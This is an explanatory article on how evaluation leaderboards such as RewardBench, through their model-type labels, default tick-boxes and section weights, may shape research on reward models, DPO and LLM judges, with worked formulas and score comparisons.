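# How category and taxonomy decisions in evaluation leaderboards steer alignment method research

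## Leaderboard categories and the alignment methods they sort

A leaderboard is a public, updated ranking of AI models by their scores on a fixed set of tests or by people's votes. Its organisers also have to sort things into categories, grouping models by how developers built them, test questions by subject, and entries by how far anyone has checked them. These categories may affect alignment research, the work of making AI models behave as people intend, because researchers might compare, cite or fund a method differently depending on where the organisers put it.

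RewardBench, a leaderboard from the Allen Institute for AI, is a small example. It ranks reward models, which score responses by how good or preferred they are. Developers use these models to train other models or to select their outputs. On 3 April 2024, Nathan Lambert, first author of the RewardBench paper, changed the leaderboard's code in a commit titled "add generative default off", according to the commit history on Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard. The commit added a tick-box for "Generative" entries, meaning language models prompted to choose between two answers. This box was unticked by default, while those for sequence classifiers, custom classifiers and DPO models stayed ticked, so the default ranking included no generative models.

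Suppose a graduate student opened the page that week to decide whether to train a classifier or prompt an existing chat model for the same job. The page showed only one side of that comparison by default, and the student would have had to notice and tick a box to see the other. The default steered the student only if the student would have acted differently with the box already ticked. The same test applies to larger cases. Categories steer research if people would have compared, cited or funded different methods under different categories.

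### Reward models and their rivals

Reward models came into language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. A developer trains a language model to follow users' questions, collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In early 2023, most of the interest in post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, was in RLHF. It is now one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

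The basic data are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. A labeller reads the prompt and both responses and picks one. Sometimes the choice has a factually correct answer. For example, the coding items in RewardBench, described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), pair correct code with buggy code.

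To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

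Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training a reward model means fitting $r$ to many such pairs. The developer takes a language model, adds a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjusts the weights to make this loss small, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

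$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The resulting model is called a sequence classifier, after the software class most developers use to build one. It is easy to test because an item counts as correct whenever the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would be correct on half the items.

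In the reinforcement-learning step the language model under training, which researchers call the policy and write as $\pi$, produces responses and the reward model scores them. The developer maximises the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this term, the policy could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

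A reward model is also useful without further training. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the user receives the highest-scoring response, whose index is $\arg\max_j r_j$. A good benchmark score does not predict performance equally well in both uses, so the top-ranked model can suit one and not the other. In *RewardBench 2*, the successor to the first benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models each pick from 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, where the score distinguished weak reward models from decent ones but little else. When the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, even top scorers often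 failed to help.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives

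$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their scores, and so it cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can apply to the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

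The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. If training has made the chosen response ten times as likely as before and left the rejected one's probability unchanged, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the gap in implicit reward is about 0.23. Anyone with both the trained model and its reference model can compute the implicit reward for any response, so a leaderboard of reward models can include chat models that were never intended to grade responses.

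Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO in several comparisons, while many leading models still use DPO and its relatives because they are simpler to run. A developer choosing between them has reason to look for a ranking, and how it groups the two methods could affect the choice.

Generative reward models, also called LLM judges, give their verdicts in text. A developer gives a language model judging instructions, the user's prompt and two responses, and asks for a verdict. Some developers ask for a rating of one response at a time, and some train models specially for judging, but an ordinary chat model can also be used. Lambert, in the version of November 2026, still places these judges behind other reward models on reward model evaluations, though the gap can be small. Malik and colleagues ranked both kinds in one table in 2025 and marked the judges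 with an asterisk. A reward model that was not a judge came first with 84.1, a specialised judge came second with 82.1, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth with 79.5. Filtering out the judges would have removed the runner-up and much of the top ten.

### What the organisers decide

A leaderboard has many parts besides its ranking table, and each can go wrong separately. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024), a study of leaderboards for large general-purpose models, identified eight types of recurring defect across nine components. Confusing elements were the most common type, and the ranking table had the most defects. The parts that matter for steering research are those where an organiser could reasonably have decided otherwise.

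Before a leaderboard sorts models into categories, its maintainers decide which models to include. Lambert and colleagues put the scores of private companies' models on the public RewardBench leaderboard but left them out of the paper because other researchers could not reproduce the scores. The paper and the leaderboard therefore showed different sets of models on the same test.

Model-type labels sort entries by how developers trained or built them, and specialists disagree on where to draw the lines. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates discriminative reward models, which output a number through a linear layer, from generative ones, which write critiques or supply the probabilities of particular words. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the same two categories and puts DPO in the discriminative one, as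 an "implicit" reward model. RewardBench's organisers gave DPO its own type, and by June 2024 the leaderboard's description on Hugging Face extended that type to other methods with implicit rewards. With the same score, a model trained with DPO could rank first in its group under RewardBench's scheme and in the middle of a larger group under the 2025 paper's.

A leaderboard's category labels can spread to another field, at least where organisers start from existing code. KwaiVGI's *VideoGen-RewardBench*, a leaderboard for reward models that score generated video, is based on RewardBench and kept most of its model types, including sequence classifier, custom classifier and generative, but not DPO.

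Leaderboards also group test items into task sections, such as chat, safety or reasoning, and score each section separately. They then weight the section scores and combine them into an aggregate score, which determines the ranking. RewardBench gave a section of older test sets half weight because, according to its description on Hugging Face, entrants could raise that score by training on the public data that accompanies those sets. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, used a plain average of six sections. Both rules are defensible, but they favour somewhat different models.

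The remaining decisions concern presentation. The default view, which includes Lambert's unticked box, is the rows, columns and sort order that a visitor sees before changing any setting. A flag is a mark that sets one entry apart. On its video leaderboard, KwaiVGI puts an asterisk beside models with outside scores that its team has not verified. A flagged model keeps its place in the order, so the flag's effect depends on how readers interpret it.

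The table below, with invented models and scores, shows how much presentation alone can do.

| Model | Type | Chat | Safety | Average | Rank, all types shown | Rank, generative hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generative | 94 | 84 | 89 | 1 | not shown |
| B | Sequence classifier | 84 | 90 | 87 | 2 | 1 |
| C | DPO | 90 | 76 | 83 | 3 | 2 |

The makers of A and B can both truthfully claim first place from the same scores. If the generative box is unticked by default, a casual visitor will see B ranked first. Changing the weights can also put B ahead, even with every type displayed. If chat counts at half weight, B scores 88.0 and A scores 87.3.

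*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) cites a review of the leaderboard for MS MARCO, a widely used dataset, which found no significant difference in performance between the top three models. If the leading models are that close, splitting the ranking into types mostly adds winners, some of which win by chance.

The argument that leaderboards can reward something other than what their users value predates reward-model leaderboards. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applied the microeconomic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, by treating both leaderboards and practitioners as consumers of models. A leaderboard's utility depends only on a model's rank. A practitioner benefits from any rise in accuracy, and also cares about size, speed, energy use, fairness and how a model handles unfamiliar input. Suppose a simple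 baseline reaches 78% on a task, a somewhat better model 81% and the best model 92%. The ranking gives developers no reason to build a light model that reaches about 85%, even if many users would want one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conceded that developers still built cheaper models because low cost has its own rewards, which limits how much steering anyone should expect from a ranking. They proposed that leaderboards report properties such as size and energy use, and let users filter and re-weight the table. RewardBench's tick-boxes are a modest version of this proposal, except that the organisers choose which boxes are ticked by default.

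### Comparison, citation and funding

Leaderboard categories could steer what researchers compare, what they cite and what funders pay for. Each effect can occur without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Comparison means which methods researchers test against each other, and it is most visible in the results tables of papers. Researchers have a motive to care about categories because a narrower category is easier to lead and, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, state-of-the-art performance is a key factor in peer review. How far they act on this motive is less clear. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study with computer scientists, notes that there is still little empirical evidence on how researchers use language model leaderboards in everyday work. Good evidence that categories affect comparison would be a label or default that changed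 while scores stayed the same, followed by a change in which methods new papers tested against, with no such change for similar methods that were not relabelled. A researcher's own account of dropping a baseline because it was in another category would also count. The number of entries of each type is poor evidence because it can have other causes. DPO models outnumbered classifiers when RewardBench began, for example, and Lambert and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of DPO.

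Citation counts are hard to interpret as evidence of a leaderboard's influence, because a paper may cite a leaderboard only for its test data, and a method may gather citations because it works. A citing sentence is better evidence if it gives a rank or category as the reason for choosing a method (for example, "the best open sequence classifier"). A rise in citations after an organiser moved a method to a new category would also be some evidence, if comparable methods that stayed in their categories saw no such rise.

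Funding includes grants, computing time and salaried staff. Evidence that leaderboard categories influence funding would have to come from documents, such as a call for proposals that names a category as a target, the rules of a prize, or a successful application that relies on a rank within a category. Companies pay for much of the work on reward models and seldom publish why they backed one approach over another, so the absence of such documents is weak evidence either way. Where they do exist, their dates matter because a funder may have chosen a method before any leaderboard had a category for it. Even if the category came first, that would not prove that it influenced the funding decision.

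## RewardBench's grouping of reward models by training method and architecture

RewardBench's 2024 leaderboard assigned each model one of four types and gave a random-guessing baseline a fifth label. Visitors could show or hide each type. The RewardBench paper used the same types to compare DPO models with classifiers. Several later benchmarks adopted part of the scheme.

The public RewardBench leaderboard has included model types since its launch on 20 March 2024. Lambert added the type column between 14 February and 7 March, judging by the neighbouring entries in the commit history of *reward-bench*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) page that hosts the leaderboard. Because there was no earlier public version without types, only the later revisions allow a before-and-after comparison of their effect.

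### What puts a model in each type

The leaderboard's source file briefly defines each type. Its definitions of sequence classifiers and generative models match the descriptions above. The DPO type includes related methods such as KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. Custom classifiers are research models with other architectures or training objectives, which read two responses at once or produce scores in some other unusual way.

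These definitions classify models by different criteria. A model counts as a sequence classifier because of its architecture, as a DPO model because of its training objective, and as a generative model because of how people use it, so one model can fit two types. Ai2's launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024), ranked Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct third overall and described it as a DPO model. Mixtral is also an ordinary chat model, so anyone could have prompted it to pick the better of two answers. The same weights would then have counted as a generative entry, probably with a different score.

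"Custom classifier" is a residual category for reward models whose only common feature is that they depart from the standard design. The source file's two examples are PairRM, a small model with 400 million parameters, and Stanford's SteamSHP. In the paper by Lambert and colleagues, the category held the two best open models, ArmoRM, which scored 89.0, and a pairwise preference model from the same group, which scored 85.7. A visitor who selected only sequence classifiers, knowing that most reward models are of that type, would have missed both.

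The table below gives the best open model of each type in the paper by Lambert and colleagues.

| Type | What the definition depends on | Best open model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom classifier | Departure from the standard classifier | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 89.0 |
| Sequence classifier | Architecture | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 83.6 |
| DPO | Training objective | StableLM 2 12B Chat | 77.4 |
| Generative | Manner of use | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 75.4 |

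The leaderboard made it easy to find the best model of each type. By early summer 2024 its code renumbered the rows after every filter, as the lines around one commit on Hugging Face show, so a visitor who selected a single type saw its models ranked from 1. Lambert and colleagues also named Llama 3 70B Instruct and Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, the best open LLM judges, but added that both scored well below the classifiers.

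The "Model Types" row of checkboxes on the RewardBench leaderboard mixed several kinds of categories. In April 2024 it included "AI2 Experiments", which grouped models by who trained them, in this case the institute itself. The leaderboard later dropped that box and added "Prior Sets", a task section made of older preference test sets. Toggling it changed the scores but not which models were listed.

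A more serious difficulty is that the types of entry serve different purposes. Most DPO entries are finished chat models built to talk to people, whereas a classifier is a tool for training another model or selecting its outputs. Lambert and colleagues recommended RewardBench as a quick check on the safety behaviour of a DPO model, because such a model needs no further reinforcement learning before release. A classifier's safety score is only indirect evidence about the chat model that a developer will later train with it. If a classifier scores ten points above a DPO model, some of the gap may exist because only the classifier's developer was trying to build a grader.

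### The unticked generative box

Until 3 April 2024, the leaderboard had no generative type, and its description listed generative judges as "coming soon". That day, according to the line-by-line record on Hugging Face, Lambert made a commit titled "add generative default off". It added a definition of the type and a tick-box, unticked by default, on each of three tabs (the main ranking, a detailed version and the older test sets). The same commit added links for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it seems to have prepared the page for those companies' chat models.

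The new type was hidden from the start, so Lambert did not remove a comparison that visitors already had. After the commit, the student in the earlier example could have found more on the page than before, but only by ticking the box.

The commit message includes no reason for the default. The reason may have been reproducibility, which is why Lambert and colleagues kept private companies' models out of their paper, or ordinary caution about a new kind of entry. Neither would suggest an attempt to favour classifiers, but the default would have affected casual visitors the same way whatever the motive.

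The default soon changed. Lambert first replaced any label containing the word "generative" with plain "Generative", in a commit titled "update model type" that Hugging Face lists directly after a change of 23 April. This kept specially trained judges such as Prometheus in the same type as general chat models such as Llama 3. Lambert's next commit, titled "change defaul visibility" [sic] and preserved in a copied leaderboard called *href / app.py*, ticked the generative box by default on the main and detailed tabs but left it unticked on the tab for older test sets.

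According to the file list of Ai2's *reward-bench*, the next commit, "add colors", dates from about May or June 2024. Generative models were therefore missing from the default ranking for at least 20 days and probably no more than about two months. Lambert had stopped using the types to hide models, but the colours still marked each row's type, with yellow for sequence classifiers, blue for generative models and shades of grey for the rest.

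Steering is hard to detect over such a short period. Researchers usually take months to plan and run a comparison, so few papers could have depended on how the page looked in those weeks. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and reward models built on it soon rose to the top of the ranking. If papers written that summer included more or fewer LLM judges, the default would be only one of several possible causes.

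The tick-boxes described here belong to the 2024 leaderboard. Ai2 rebuilt the page from a new template around February 2025, according to a September 2025 file list of its *reward-bench*. Ai2 continued to choose which models to show after the rebuild. For example, a commit from around August 2025 hides "preview" models.

### DPO models against classifiers

DPO models looked competitive at launch, taking three of the top five places in Ai2's ranking of more than 30 models. A classifier, Starling-RM-34B, was first. Ai2 encouraged researchers to use the leaderboard to inform "their experimental design decisions", so it intended to influence what people built. By the time Lambert and colleagues had evaluated more than 80 models, classifiers of one type or the other held the first seven places among open models.

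Lambert and colleagues concluded that DPO models fail to generalise to popular preference test sets and vary more in performance. In their results for models with about 7 billion parameters, five DPO models scored between 66.4 and 73.4 overall, while five leading classifiers scored between 79.3 and 89.0. On the older preference test sets, the DPO models scored between 47.7 and 53.5, roughly what guessing would give, and the classifiers scored between 71.7 and 75.3.

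This comparison is confounded by differences other than training method, including the base model. The three best of those classifiers use Llama 3 as their base, and none of the five DPO models do. Lambert and colleagues found that only large models and models trained on Llama 3 did well on the harder chat items and on reasoning, so some of the classifiers' apparent advantage probably comes from Llama 3.

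Training data is another difference, and it can affect scores considerably. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta are both DPO models with the same base model, and they differ only in how their developers filtered one preference dataset. In RewardBench's safety section, alpha scored 74.3 and beta scored 61.0.

Training data may also explain part of the gap on the older test sets. Some classifiers that did well on them, including PairRM, had trained on the training portions of the same datasets. The Starling classifiers did well without that training, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the older test sets needed substantial further research.

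Two of the ten models allow a fairer comparison because both start from the same base model, Mistral 7B. The classifier RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3 and the DPO model Zephyr-7B-alpha scored 73.4, a gap of 5.9 points. Without the older test sets, which count at half weight, the unweighted averages of the other four sections are 79.8 and 75.9, a gap of 3.9 points. Zephyr scored higher on the harder chat items, 62.5 to 58.1, but much lower on safety. The two models also differ in their preference data, so even the smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of DPO versus classifier training.

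The DPO type also includes two model families with such different strengths that an average for "DPO models" would describe neither well. Among Ai2's Tülu 2 models, larger versions scored higher, from 71.7 with 7 billion parameters to 76.1 with 70 billion. Among Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 chat models, size made little difference, and the largest scored lowest. The Qwen models were also better at the hard chat items than at the easy ones. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 69.1 on the hard items and 53.6 on the easy ones, whereas the Tülu model of the same size scored 56.1 and 97.5.

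In an online comment after the release, Lambert attributed the large number of DPO entries to DPO's popularity in a design space that researchers had not explored well. Lambert did not expect this to change much, but said that more people had already started training reward models since the release.

That last remark is the closest the organisers come to saying that RewardBench influenced research, but it doesn't show that the grouping by type had an effect. If the release did prompt people to train classifiers, the cause could have been the existence of a public test, regardless of how it grouped models. Before RewardBench, developers had few ways to show that a new reward model was good. Lambert also linked to a training guide for reward models in the same comment, and a good guide can increase the number of entries by itself. Better evidence for the grouping's influence would be a developer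 who chose to build a classifier because the DPO group looked weak.

### The same data for both methods

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison that removes much of the confounding. The benchmark's 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code are designed to test whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style. In chat, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the correct and incorrect responses, with the errors added deliberately. Each response has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists.

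The three versions of the correct response and the three of the incorrect one make nine pairings per prompt. A pairing is easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if both have the same style, and hard if the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model that just gives higher scores to long, well-formatted text will do well on the easy pairings and badly on the hard ones. The overall accuracy is the average across all pairings.

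To compare the methods, Liu and colleagues tested four pairs of models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each consisting of a sequence classifier and a DPO model trained on the same preference dataset. They scored each DPO model twice, with and without its reference model (Tülu 2 13B).

| Preference dataset | DPO without reference model | Sequence classifier | DPO with reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
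| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

The DPO model beat the classifier on all four datasets by 2.0 to 5.3 points when scored with its reference model, but lost on all four by 3.3 to 9.5 points when scored without it. Leaving out the reference model lowered the DPO model's score by 6.3 to 14.2 points, so how the evaluators computed the score mattered more than the choice of training method.

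A likely reason is the form of the implicit reward, which is $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ apart from the factor $\beta$. Without the reference model, only $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ remains. This is a sum of one term per token (a word or piece of a word), and no term is above zero, so a longer response usually gets a lower score regardless of its quality. Subtracting the reference model's value removes much of this penalty because that value includes the same penalty. On RM-Bench, a model that simply preferred short responses would be right in many pairings where the correct response is the short one and wrong in many where it is the long one, so its accuracy would average near 50%. The scores without the reference model do average 50.1 over the four datasets.

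RewardBench's DPO type included both ordinary DPO models and entries with the suffix "-ref-free", which the evaluators scored without a reference model. A visitor who filtered by type would have seen the two together, although on RM-Bench this difference in scoring had a larger effect than the difference between DPO models and classifiers.

The test by Liu and colleagues is better evidence about the two methods than the comparison in the RewardBench paper, but it is small. It covers four datasets, one family of models and one benchmark, and some of the scores are low, with the classifier trained on Chatbot Arena data barely better than guessing. It also measures accuracy on pairs, which only partly predicts how useful a reward model is in training. Across models and tasks, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) between RM-Bench accuracy and the performance of language models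 trained with the same reward models. They report a correlation of 0.21 for RewardBench.

RM-Bench's ranking gives the opposite impression of DPO from its matched test. Only two of the top 20 models were DPO models, in 14th and 15th place, and the top 13 were all classifiers. The two results are compatible because developers who wanted the best possible grader had mostly built classifiers, on newer base models and with newer data. The top of a ranking by type therefore reflects where developers have put their effort as well as which method works.

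The two DPO models in that top 20 also had opposite strengths, though their overall scores were only a point apart. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on the easy pairings and 69.4% on the hard ones, the best hard score of the 20. Tülu 2 DPO 13B scored 86.9% on the easy pairings and 37.7% on the hard ones, much like the classifiers around it. The label "DPO" was therefore almost no help to someone looking for a reward model that isn't misled by style.

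### The types in later benchmarks

RM-Bench labeled its models with three of RewardBench's types: sequence classifier, custom classifier and DPO. Other benchmarks used the scheme more directly, and in one case a model's type determined whether the researchers could test it.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether leading reward models are robust to small changes in their input. They altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or swapping the format of mathematical answers. Some leading models were brittle, and the format swap alone could reduce a model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

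Wu and colleagues took their candidate models from RewardBench on 2 December 2024, choosing the top ten sequence classifiers and the top ten generative models. They kept only the newest version from each family of classifiers, which left seven, and tested the three generative models that were publicly accessible. Because they drew only from these two categories, custom classifiers and DPO models were excluded regardless of score.

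In this documented case, a leaderboard's types shaped a comparison between models. This does not prove steering, because Wu and colleagues might have divided the field the same way without RewardBench. Classifiers and LLM judges need different code, and a study of robustness has good reason to include both. Among generative models, the requirement for public access also excluded more candidates than any other criterion. Still, the exclusion of custom classifiers is hard to explain by anything except their label. Wu and colleagues found that both classifiers and generative models were brittle, but they did not test the types they left out.

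KwaiVGI copied RewardBench's definitions of model types almost word for word for its leaderboard of video reward models. The definition of a generative model still refers to choosing "between two answers", although the models there compare videos. In February 2025 the leaderboard had five entries, which were three sequence classifiers, one generative model and one model labelled "Others", a type missing from the list of definitions. No entry used the custom classifier type. The organisers seem to have adopted the scheme as it was and adjusted it when a model didn't fit. With only five entries, the types probably did little to help anyone find a model.

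*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler division. It tested more than 20 reward models on long responses and sorted them into sequence classifiers and generative models. DPO was no longer a category and appeared only in model names. The name of one classifier, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO-RM-RB2, suggests that its developers took a model already trained with DPO and trained it further as a classifier. Huang and colleagues sorted it by architecture, but under RewardBench's 2024 definitions its training history would point to a different type.

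The paper concluded that classifiers perform better overall, but its scores for the leading models give this limited support. The 16 classifiers in its table average 70.2 and the six generative models 70.3, and each type has three of the top six places. Classifiers look stronger relative to their size, since the first-place model, a classifier, has only 3 billion parameters. Generative models did better on reasoning, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2 and most classifiers scored about 70.

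Huang and colleagues also found that a generative model's score depends heavily on how evaluators prompt it. They had some judges rate each response separately in one run and select the best of several in another. One judge, Selene-1-Mini, scored 25.6 when rating and 57.3 when selecting, largely because 71% of its answers in the rating run were invalid. Even judges that follow the format often give two responses the same rating, which the benchmark counts as an error. As with DPO models and their reference models, the scoring procedure can affect a model's score more than its type does.

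In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers and generative models on the same data, and the classifiers generalised better to responses of other lengths. Like the matched test in RM-Bench, this experiment gives better evidence about the methods than a ranking of models from different developers, but it did not include DPO.

Researchers might have stopped treating DPO models as reward models for several practical reasons. Computing an implicit reward requires running two models, and the evaluator has to know which reference model the developer used. Lambert and colleagues could include a DPO model only when its reference model was available. General chat models also became much better judges after 2024, so anyone who wanted a chat model as a grader could prompt one. RewardBench's unfavourable comparison may have contributed, but none of the later benchmark papers cites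 it as a reason for leaving DPO models out.

It is also unclear whether RewardBench 2 still ranks DPO models. Huang and colleagues give a RewardBench 2 score for all 22 models in their table, but they selected only classifiers and generative models, so the absence of DPO models from the table doesn't show whether the leaderboard has a DPO type.

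## RewardBench's task sections and their weights

RewardBench's aggregate score combines five task sections with fixed weights. Changing the weights changes the ranking, and DPO models gain or lose the most.

| Section | Items | What the reward model should prefer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | The clearly better of two replies to an ordinary request | 1 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A reply that follows the instruction over one that only looks good | 1 |
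| Safety | 740 | A refusal if the request is harmful, an answer if it only sounds harmful | 1 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics over a flawed version | 1 |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | The reply favoured in four older preference test sets | 0.5 |

Lambert and colleagues took most of RewardBench's items from existing tests. The Chat section comes from AlpacaEval and MT Bench, two chatbot tests. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, a set designed to fool LLM judges, for example with a polished answer to a slightly different question. Reasoning has 984 programming items in six languages and 447 mathematics items.

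Individual items vary more in weight than sections do. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally, although code has more than twice as many items. One Chat item therefore moves the aggregate score about as much as five and a half code items. Conversation also gets more weight because it has two sections, Chat and Chat Hard, which make up 27% of the items outside Prior Sets but 44% of the total weight.

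A section affects the ranking only if models score differently on it. Among the ten best open models in the paper, Chat scores range from 96.6 to 99.4 and Reasoning scores from 73.9 to 97.3, so Reasoning affects their order far more even though the two sections have equal weight.

Chat and Chat Hard also differ in response length. In more than half of the Chat items, the chosen responses average at least three times the length of the rejected ones, while in most of LLMBar's adversarial items the rejected response is usually longer. The classifier Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9 on Chat but 31.3 on the largest adversarial set. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO model, scored 57.3 on Chat and 83.6 on that adversarial set. On the one adversarial set with responses of similar length, Starling scored 76.6 and Qwen 46.8. Much of Qwen's apparent skill at hard chat may therefore be a preference for short answers.

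The Safety averages appear to contain an error. Part of the section comes from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Lambert and colleagues list 154 XSTest items that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. They break down the safety results of eight models, and all eight published averages match the breakdowns only if the two counts are swapped. The swap favours models that refuse too readily. StableLM 2 12B Chat preferred answering in only 56.8% of the harmless cases, and its published safety score of 82.6 would fall to 78.1 with the listed counts. UltraRM-13B, which leans towards answering everything, would rise from 54.3 to 58.0.

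### The half weight on Prior Sets

Besides the risk that entrants would train on the matching public data, Lambert and colleagues gave noise and a "lack of clearly defined tasks" as reasons for the half weight. The people who labelled such data often disagreed with one another, which limits accuracy on earlier validation sets to between 60 and 70%. The aggregate score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

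Two models near the middle of the published top 20 show the effect of the last term. RM-Mistral-7B is a sequence classifier, and StableLM 2 12B Chat is a DPO model.

| | RM-Mistral-7B | StableLM 2 12B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Chat Hard | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Safety | 87.1 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| Prior Sets | 75.3 | 48.4 |
| Score with Prior Sets at half weight | 79.3 | 77.4 |
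| Average without Prior Sets | 79.8 | 81.0 |

RM-Mistral-7B's four main scores add up to 319.1. Adding half its Prior Sets score, 37.65, and dividing by 4.5 gives 79.3. StableLM's four main scores add up to 324.1, but half its Prior Sets score is only 24.2, so it ends at 77.4. Without Prior Sets, each sum is divided by four and StableLM leads, 81.0 to 79.8.

StableLM's scores on the four main sections add up to 5.0 points more than RM-Mistral-7B's, but it trails by 26.9 on Prior Sets. The models would therefore tie if Prior Sets had a weight of about 0.19, and RM-Mistral-7B would lead at any larger weight. The reversal is also sensitive to the XSTest counts. With the listed counts, StableLM's average without Prior Sets would be 79.9, only 0.1 above RM-Mistral-7B's, assuming that RM-Mistral-7B's safety score stayed the same.

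Dropping Prior Sets leaves the top five of the 20 models in the same order. Below them, DPO models generally rise. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, for example, moves from 14th to 10th, while Llama 3 70B Instruct, a generative model, falls from 11th to 15th. Lambert and colleagues wrote that RewardBench's results "flatter the recent DPO methods, except for the Prior Sets section". The older sets belong in the score if they measure real human preferences, because they expose a weakness that the other sections miss, but not if they mostly reward familiarity with old datasets.

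The public leaderboard at first included Prior Sets by default. If a model had no score for that section, the leaderboard averaged its other four scores. In *Separate Scores*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, Haoxiang-Wang, the first author of the ArmoRM paper, objected that this favoured those models, since most models do worse on Prior Sets than on the other sections. Wang pointed out that ArmoRM ranked below Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM, which scored 89.0 without Prior Sets. ArmoRM scored 89.0 with Prior Sets and would have scored 90.8 without it.

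After the developer of a classifier complained about missing scores, Lambert first replied that visitors could already exclude the prior sets with a tick-box, then excluded them by default. The commit, preserved in *href / app.py*, is titled "prior sets off by default" and probably dates from mid-2024. From then on, the default public ranking put StableLM above RM-Mistral-7B, reversing their order in the paper. Since the change responded to a classifier developer's complaint about missing scores, the gain for DPO models such as StableLM was probably a side effect.

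### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Lambert and colleagues had not yet shown that a reward model with a high score would train a better language model, and called testing this a crucial next step. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, as part of their work on a new benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

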